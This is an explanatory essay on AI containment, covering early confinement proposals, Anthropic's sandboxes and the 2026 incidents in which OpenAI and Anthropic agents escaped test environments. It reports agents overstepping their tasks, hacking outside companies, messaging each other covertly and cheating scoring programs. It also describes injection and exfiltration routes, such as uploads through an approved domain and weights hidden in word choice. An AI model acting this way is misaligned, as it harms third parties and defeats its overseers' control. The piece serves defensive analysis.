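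Total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program, would prevent all of this. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical", because a program can hardly do anything, even read from a disk, without involving the operating system. He therefore allowed such calls, provided that whoever runs the confined program either trusts each program it calls not to leak or confines that program too. Such trust is hard to justify, since Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

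Blocking covert channels completely can take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested limiting how much they can carry as a less demanding alternative. Slides from Portland State University quote Lipner, who took up the problem in 1975, as saying that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

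### Live specimens and boxed AIs

Lampson worried about programs that leak, but malware analysts also have to worry about what a program does. They need to run a live specimen to see how it behaves, so they run it in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, that is cut off from the office network. Many specimens do nothing until they can contact a server, so analysts often provide a fake one. After each test, they delete the virtual machine and start the next test from a clean copy. Some malware stays inactive if it detects a virtual machine, so a quiet specimen may still be harmful.

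*Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of proposals for containing AI, uses malicious software as an analogy because AI containment had no well-developed vocabulary of its own. The analogy is useful but limited. A captured worm usually has a fixed set of techniques, while an AI agent can try something new each time a barrier stops it. A malware laboratory can also isolate its specimens far more tightly than an AI company can isolate a model that it wants to write software, because the laboratory doesn't need the worm to do any work.

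Early writers on AI containment mostly imagined a machine much more intelligent than the people containing it, and called the barriers around it a box. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an AI version of the confinement problem and proposed a protocol for talking to such a machine. The protocol centers on safe questions, which people could eventually answer without the machine's help.

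In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer. Each would take three years to develop and test, and they seem equally likely to work. Suppose that exactly one of them does. A scientist who guesses will need three years with luck and six without, so the average is

(3 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4.5 years

Suppose researchers ask an AI which of two cures to try first. The work takes three years if the AI answers correctly and six if it lies, which is no worse than an unlucky guess. The answer is also a single bit, so it has almost no room for a hidden message.

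Few valuable questions are this safe. A scientist who asks for the formula of a new drug gets a long answer that may be very hard to check. Even one-bit answers add up, because 20 of them are enough to pick one of about a million (2^20) research plans. Yampolskiy did not expect secure confinement to last, and in a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he hoped that the protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes confined systems that can only answer questions as safer than systems with more freedom, but warns that they could still manipulate people or make people dependent on them.

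In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy moved the subject closer to ordinary computer security. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The researchers argued that testing such a system before using it, as a careful developer would, might itself be dangerous because the system could have an incentive to tamper with its test environment or copy itself onto the internet.

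In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of software flaws. For every major sandboxing product they checked, it listed critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. They therefore recommended combining several kinds of barrier and adding tripwires, which are alarms that shut the system down if it behaves dangerously. The tripwires have to be outside the part of the computer that the AI controls, or the AI could disable them.

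Babcock and colleagues pointed out that an air gap does not stop an AI inside a laboratory from falsifying its test results, interfering with the monitoring software or altering the hardware so that its changes survive a restart. But they also worried that if barriers are too strict to work with, a frustrated researcher may break one to get something done. They therefore proposed light, medium and heavy containment. Heavy containment would restrict even the AI's messages, so that it could not send anything complex enough to manipulate the reader.

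Turchin (2021) modelled an ideal AI box on the layered safety systems of nuclear power plants. He considered confinement a poor solution by itself but a useful addition to other solutions.

### How Anthropic contains Claude in its products

Today's agents have much more freedom than the boxed machines in these proposals. They read people's files, run commands and use the internet, because customers pay for agents that can. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how the company limits the damage its agents can do. Willison (2026), a software developer, welcomed the account because companies rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to judge them. The account covers Anthropic's products but not the environments where the company trains and tests its models.

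The barriers differ between three products:

| Product | Where Claude's commands run | Barrier | What Claude can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | Anthropic's servers | A container, or lightweight sandbox, with temporary storage for each session | Files in that session |
| Claude Code, a programming tool | The user's computer | A sandbox enforced by the operating system | Can read files, but can change them only in the project folder |
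| Claude Cowork, for general office work | The user's computer | A virtual machine | Folders the user has shared |

The virtual machine has its own operating system and has no access to the rest of the user's computer. Some of its limits are enforced from outside, so they would hold even if Claude gained full control of the virtual machine. Anthropic chose this stricter barrier for Cowork partly because office workers can't be expected to judge whether a command is dangerous. Programmers often can, so Claude Code asks for their permission before doing anything its sandbox doesn't allow.

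The next layer is network access, which Claude Code's sandbox denies by default and Cowork limits to approved addresses. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a shared file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account at Anthropic. Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers, so their address had to be on the approved list, and the filter let the upload through. Lampson would have called this a legitimate channel. Anthropic's filter now checks whose account a request is for as well as its destination.

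Another layer limits the credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, that an agent can use. Cowork keeps the user's own credentials outside the virtual machine, so Claude can't leak them, and gives Claude a pass for a single session. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's defences by tricking a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. Hidden among its ordinary-looking instructions was one to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Safeguards against suspicious outsiders had nothing to detect because the instructions came from the user. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach, or blocked the outgoing connection, would have prevented the leak.

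Human approval turned out to be a weak layer. Users of Claude Code accepted about 93% of its requests for permission, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Adding the sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%, because Claude no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe. Users can also let a second AI model decide. That model wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions in which Claude oversteps its task. If Claude overstepped ten times and each miss were independent, the chance that at least one action got through would be

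1 − 0.83^10 ≈ 84%

Anthropic therefore treats the second model as an addition to a sandbox and not as a replacement for one.

Isolation can also make an AI harder to monitor. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not see inside the virtual machine, because the isolation that stopped Claude from seeing outside it also blocked the software. Administrators can collect activity logs afterwards, but these logs don't provide live monitoring.

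In Anthropic's experience, widely used sandboxing software held up well, and the parts Anthropic had built itself were more likely to fail. Anthropic has also seen Claude leave a sandbox to finish an assigned task, with no attacker involved. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes but is better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

### The failures of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face was possible because a sandbox at OpenAI failed to keep the company's agents off the internet. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop models from hacking, to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent was supposed to work in its own isolated environment, and the network controls were meant to prevent unauthorised connections and keep the agents'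 network activity visible.

Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal server that supplied packages it fetched from the internet. Because the server was not confined, the agents' confinement depended on it being trustworthy, as Lampson's rule would predict. The server had flaws unknown to OpenAI, which agents exploited to get online. Agents also used the server to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately.

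According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents searched other companies' systems for test answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July they also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

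Impossible tasks seem to have been part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI to produce METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message system, and that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat. OpenAI found that many of them continued the attack to get past a check that its scoring program did not make.

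OpenAI had warnings before the breach. An agent left the first message on the server on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call said the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity disabled the server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The people in charge of the repair did not know about the message system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

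OpenAI has since isolated the research model's weights and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor the models' written reasoning. According to CyberScoop, it is also changing how it trains them because it regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A better sandbox would have stopped these agents earlier, but agents that gave up on the impossible task would not have tested the sandbox at all.

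Anthropic has also had containment failures. Business Standard describes a test in which a researcher asked an early version of its model Mythos to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message. The escape was a test result rather than an accident, but Mythos then took further steps that nobody had asked for and gained broad access to the internet. Anthropic reported this when it decided to limit the model's initial release.

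A more serious case came to light at the end of July. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. Tests of this kind should confine attacks to practice targets, but these reached real systems, and a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 of them. In August Anthropic said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

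OpenAI's new precautions did not prevent another failure. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. That is much less harmful than breaking into a company, but OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

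On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company tested its models without adequate safeguards, made misleading statements about safety and created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the complaint also describes access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

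No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", and that it has made an extensive and open effort to deal with it. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

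which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, and it could also order OpenAI to give up profits. But the state's request for a court order to change how the company tests its models would probably have more effect on containment than the fines.

### Can containment last?

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think no box can make a very capable AI both safe and useful. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they accept that a safe box is easy to build. A company could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. But then the AI could not do what it was built for, such as curing a disease or inventing something.

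Suppose instead that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, who builds whatever it designs. If the AI is much more intelligent than any human, Alice will have to do many things she does not fully understand, and the AI will in effect be acting through her. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this would be true even if the AI never tricked her into opening the box, although they think it could do that too. Yudkowsky reports that he once played the AI in a private online conversation and persuaded the other player to let him out. This is an anecdote about two people, and nobody else can examine the conversation.

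Their argument is strongest where nobody can check the AI's work, but people often can. If a confined model reports a flaw in a program, an engineer can confirm it before changing anything. The answer to Yampolskiy's safe question is a small example of useful output that would do limited harm if it were a lie. Some options therefore exist between a sealed box and an open one, but companies have strong commercial reasons to keep loosening the confinement. Yudkowsky and Soares now find the whole debate "rather quaint", because developers connect their models to the internet, email and other software as fast as they can. OpenAI's package server fits this description, since the company provided it to make the agents' work easier.

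In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues from the Hugging Face attack that attempts to control AI are futile and that policy should turn to defence. Cheaper models with well-designed supporting software can match the leading ones, he writes, and anyone can download a powerful open model such as Kimi K3 and run it without restrictions. Controls can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the leading US models refused to help because of their restrictions on hacking, so it used a Chinese model.

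Schneier's list of futile controls includes export restrictions, kill switches, pauses in research and limits on who may use a model, but not sandboxes. His argument shows that containment at OpenAI can't protect Hugging Face from somebody else's agents, and that Hugging Face would need strong defences even if every US developer contained its models perfectly. It doesn't follow that OpenAI can stop containing its own agents. Strong defences also complement containment, because a well-defended company is a harder target for an escaped agent.

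Thiergart took a position between these views in a conference talk in May 2025, more than a year before Schneier's essay. She said that no design could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment could "buy time" by preventing a model from immediately copying itself out or taking over its data centre while people look for better solutions. Babcock and colleagues had similarly seen their AI containers as a way to test a system until its developers could make it safe without one.

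How useful an early warning is depends on how people respond to it. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet without permission, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face's production servers. That was enough time to stop the tests and find out what was wrong. But the team that saw the problem in May and the people who handled the outage in July did not combine their information, and the tests continued.

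## The same barriers tested against both threats

If a developer builds one set of barriers to stop both theft and an AI escaping, some of them will work against only one of these threats. A perfect defence against theft would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and an engineer can still copy a company's best model onto a disk and steal it even if the company's agents never leave their sandboxes.

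### How theft and escape differ

A thief is a person or organisation that wants something the developer has, and fear of the consequences may deter them. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden tampering in AI models, notes that a state caught attacking US companies faces diplomatic costs and possible retaliation. A misbehaving model may not be trying to take anything the developer owns, and the threat of prison does not deter it. OpenAI's agents, for example, were trying to pass a test.

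A state can also make a model serve its ends by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. *AI Integrity* judges states to be the most likely attackers of this kind. The developer would then see an agent misbehaving, and might look for a fault in its training instead of looking for a spy.

Under the SL5 draft, an outside spy would have to get onto the site, into the isolated network and then into the weight enclave, where the model already runs. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) sums up US government definitions of insider risk in two elements: authorised access, and an action that does damage, intended or not. A model with access to a company's systems can meet both without any ill will.

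Theft also requires protected data to cross the boundary. An agent can attack another company by sending only commands across it, or manipulate a person outside by sending only messages. A model could do harm entirely inside the boundary by putting subtle mistakes into its developer's experiments.

An agent can delete a database with a 200-byte command, which is ten billion times smaller than the example model a thief would have to copy. A thief who loses the connection halfway through has half a model, which will not work without extensive repair, while an agent may already have finished after one command. Stolen methods are closer in size to the command, since a secret can be just a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart noted.

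A theft has succeeded once someone else holds a usable copy of the model, even if they don't run it for years. Containment fails when the model affects something outside its assigned environment, even if it takes nothing and engineers repair the damage the same day. Containment failures are often easier to notice because they have victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed escapes in July 2026 alone, but this difference does not show that thefts are rarer.

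If guards catch a spy, the developer learns little about the rest of its staff. But if a model tries and fails to break out, the developer learns that every other copy may well do the same in the same situation, because they all have the same weights.

### One facility and four attacks

This comparison uses a hypothetical facility built roughly to the SL5 draft. The example model runs in a weight enclave, and copies of it work as agents that write and run research code on the outer network. The facility has an air gap, a bandwidth cap of 100 kilobits per second, vetted staff, sandboxes for the agents and logs of what everyone does. Only its accelerators can decrypt the weights.

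The ratings in the table are judgements, not measurements, and they assume that each barrier works as designed and is the only one in place. "Strong" means the barrier would stop the attack or delay it by months, "partial" means it would close some routes or give useful warning, and "weak" means it would be a minor nuisance.

| Attack | Air gap | Bandwidth cap | Encryption inside the accelerator | Staff vetting | Sandbox | Action logs |
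|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign service takes the weights | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| An employee leaks a method | Weak | None | None | Partial | None | Weak |
| An agent attacks an outside company | Strong | Weak | None | None | Strong | Partial |
| A model copies its own weights out | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Strong | Partial |

The air gap works well against three of the attacks because it separates the facility from hackers on the internet, from companies an agent might attack and from any outside server that could receive a model's weights. But infected drives can still cross it, and a model could copy itself to other machines on the isolated network and run there without supervision. The air gap also stops the employee from emailing a document from the office, but they can still remember the method and share it outside.

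A bandwidth cap slows a spy sending out the weights and a model sending out its own weights equally. Either would need about five years, or 116 days if the file were compressed to a sixteenth of its size. Either could also send something smaller, and a model that does AI research would be well placed to train a small imitation of itself. A page describing a method or a command from an agent would get through in a fraction of a second. The cap would hinder an agent attacking other computers only if it tried to flood a server with traffic. Because the cap does not limit incoming data, the agent could download a victim's files at full speed.

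Encryption inside the accelerator hides the weights from anyone who controls the host computer, so it is a strong defense against a foreign intelligence service that has not reached the chip or the key. It does not restrain the model, because the accelerator decrypts the weights to run the model and delivers whatever the model writes, including a command that breaks into someone's server. It also does not stop an employee from explaining a method to a friend.

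The same encryption partly protects against a model that copies itself. A model does not automatically have access to the file that holds its weights. If it searched the host for that file, it would find only encrypted data, as a spy would. But an agent whose job is to write training programs might write one that leaks weights, and if the reviewers missed the problem and signed the program, the accelerator would run it.

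Vetting matters most when an attack depends on a person. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that states are recruiting insiders and using deceptive remote hiring to reach US AI technology, and warns that conventional background checks may not stop them. Even good vetting does not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking in remotely. It is still the best of the six barriers against an employee who leaks a method, though it cannot predict a careless remark. It does nothing about an AI agent that attacks another company over the network. If a model needed someone to carry its weights out on a disk, a loyal employee might refuse, but the model might also deceive them into doing it.

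The sandbox restricts only agents, so it does not stop a spy who logs in with a stolen password or an employee who reveals secrets in conversation. It helps a little if the spy works through an agent. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, cites a security firm that examined about 10,700 add-ons in a marketplace for AI agents and found that 824 (about 8%) were harmful or unauthorised. These add-ons gave their creators access to everything the agent could interact with, and a sandbox would let the agent interact with less. A working sandbox protects well against an agent that attacks outsiders or looks for its own weights, because it offers no route to the internet or to the machines that hold the weights. OpenAI's sandbox had such a route, through the server that supplied software.

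Logs can help prevent harm only if someone reads them in time. The example model's weights could be copied out over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection in less than half an hour, so the theft might be over before anyone read the log. With a cap on outgoing data, the security team would have months to notice, whether a spy or the model was sending the weights. An agent's attack may take seconds or, as at Hugging Face, days. Logs can show that an employee opened a file, but not whether they later talked about it outside work. Automatic monitoring of the logs also has weaknesses. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

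### How far the defences overlap

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues write that measures against misaligned AI "substantially overlap with nation-state defenses". This version contains no measures specific to misaligned models, so it relies heavily on that overlap to defend against them.

The same barriers largely work against both theft and a model that copies its own weights. The air gap and the cap on outgoing data are strong against either a foreign intelligence service or the model, because a very large file has to leave. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats misbehaving AI and human insiders as separate threats that can both end with an unauthorised copy of the weights. The shielded cabinets in the SL5 draft are meant to stop accidental radio signals, and they would also block messages from a model that learned to vary those signals deliberately.

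The overlap is much smaller for an agent that attacks another company. If the owner connected the facility to the internet to serve customers but kept the cap, the encryption and the vetting, the weights would still have considerable protection against a foreign intelligence service. But only the sandbox and the logs would protect an outside company from an agent.

The barriers help even less against sabotage, which the draft names as one of the two things a misaligned model might attempt. A model can falsify an experiment without sending anything out. The tests and signatures that keep a spy's code out of the enclave would also catch some of a model's bad code. But the draft lets models run experiments on the outer network with code that has not passed full human review, because research would otherwise be too slow. The restrictions on those experiments stop a bad program from spreading,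 but not from reporting a false result.

The draft's building rules also treat the threats as partly separate. The SCIF rules a company must follow depend on whether it is mainly worried about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, models acting on their own, and theft of methods. The draft does not say which rules go with which threat, but some can be guessed. Soundproof walls, for example, protect a method that researchers discuss aloud but do little to protect a weight file.

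Rinberg and colleagues detect hidden data by recomputing a model's answers, a defence that can work against a thief but fail against the model itself. The method catches only answers that an intruder has altered, and they say in a footnote that it offers no protection if a model reveals its own weights as "intended behavior". For example, an agent with permission to read part of its own weight file could hide the contents in its choice of words. The recomputed answer would contain the same words, so the method would not raise an alarm. A bandwidth cap would still slow this leak, and a rule that no agent may read weight files would prevent it, but the developer would have to add that rule as a containment measure.

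The missing measures might resemble those proposed by Pistillo and colleagues, who want US agencies to test models for misbehaviour in the conditions of their actual jobs, monitor them continuously, and keep controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past both. They argue that existing programmes against insiders leave a gap because most define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel". That gap may be closing, as SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has revised its guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020.

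The memo goes too far when it calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A developer can put the same model through a thousand tests and delete it if it fails, which it can't do with an employee. But all copies of a model share its hidden flaws, and a large group of employees rarely has the same one. The memo acknowledges that misbehaviour in an artificial test does not show that a model will misbehave at work. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as open questions what new threats AI insiders would pose and whether containment and monitoring could deal with them.

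### When secrecy gets in the way

Some protections against theft make a model harder to supervise. If the accelerator encrypts everything before the host can read it, a monitoring program on the host receives only encrypted data. The SL5 draft also suggests removing a model's reasoning from its answers to save bandwidth, but OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The monitor would therefore have to run inside the enclave, where every new version would need testing and a signature. Engineers can arrange this if they plan for it before building the enclave.

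Outside scrutiny is a harder problem, because an evaluator needs much of the same material a thief would want. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on the evaluation, its assessors may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems. *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, from the compliance company Captain Compliance, points out that testing elsewhere adds a second site to defend.

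In early October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators inside their offices could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Another source said that a company's most valuable secrets can also be evidence of how risky its model is.

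The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were more open. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. METR still has no access to the model's architecture. Withholding this is sensible protection against theft, but it may weaken the assessment, since the architecture can affect how much of a model's reasoning is visible as text. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

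OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors and provides for a secure on-site environment and disclosure periods. One of them, Transluce, has six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo Research has four months, but that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information from it because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection".

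NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

Many of these restrictions would be reasonable in any secure building, but outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects a training method or hides an embarrassing test result. A company that fears leaks also has reason to choose evaluators it already knows, which makes them less independent. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

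Secrecy rules may discourage employees from talking to evaluators at all. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

Evaluators can themselves do a good deal to protect secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames even among themselves, and keep a separate, restricted copy of their code for each evaluation. Companies can also let reviewers read material that they withhold from the public. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and let METR interview key employees, so METR could judge evidence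 that Anthropic did not want to publish. Such access depends on the company's cooperation, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should be told.

### AI systems that guard the network

Human staff can't read everything that a large number of agents do. If 1,200 agents, about as many as used the unauthorised message system at OpenAI, each ran a command every ten seconds, they would produce

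1,200 × 86,400 ÷ 10 ≈ 10.4 million commands a day

Someone checking one command per second would get through 28,800 in eight hours, so the company would need 360 people doing nothing else. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

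An AI guard needs privileges that a company would rather not give any model. It has to read the logs, and to stop an attack, it must be able to suspend accounts or cut connections. If it can suspend any account, it could lock out the security team. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that the NSA uses AI models to scan for exploitable weaknesses. If a model has scanned its own developer's network this way, a spy who hijacks it could learn the network's weaknesses, and a model that misbehaves on its own could exploit them. NIST has also acknowledged the risks of using AI to detect and respond to attacks, in a draft described by SiliconANGLE (2025).

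One solution is to copy the logs through a data diode to a separate network, where the guard can read them and alert a person but can't send anything back. This protects the facility from its guard, but the response then depends on how quickly the person on duty acts. At OpenAI, the staff on call received an alarm in June and let the test continue. A company could instead give the guard one narrow power, such as pausing an agent, and accept some interruptions from false alarms. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, recommend this general approach of limiting a model's permissions and available actions. Using a different model as the guard would also help, because a copy of the monitored model might have the same flaw.

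### One programme or two?

The SL5 Task Force treats "strong security and containment" as a single mission. This is practical because the same shielded rooms, isolated network and bandwidth cap help against both a spy and a model that tries to copy itself, so a company needs to build them only once. The early signs of trouble can also look the same. An unexplained outgoing connection could come from an intruder, a misbehaving agent or an agent that an intruder has hijacked. If two teams each have half the evidence, both might dismiss it, much as separate teams at OpenAI failed to combine what they knew before the Hugging Face attack.

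The case for two programmes is that their aims sometimes conflict, and a single manager will tend to favour one of them. A security chief responsible for preventing weight theft has good reason to limit how many people can examine a model, while the people who test it for misbehaviour want more testers with better access. A shared programme may also keep postponing containment, the less familiar problem. The SL5 draft comes from a group whose mission includes containment, but it left the measures specific to misaligned models for a later version.

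It seems best to use the same barriers and incident response team for both threats, but to make someone else responsible for containment. That person should have the authority to stop a training run and to speak freely to outside evaluators. The two threats also need separate tests, because a facility with an internet connection could pass an exfiltration test every year and still fail a containment test within an hour. The SL5 draft adopts a NIST requirement for regular exfiltration tests, in which testers could try to get 2 terabytes out through the cap. In a containment test, an agent inside a sandbox would try to get a single 200-byte message to a server outside.
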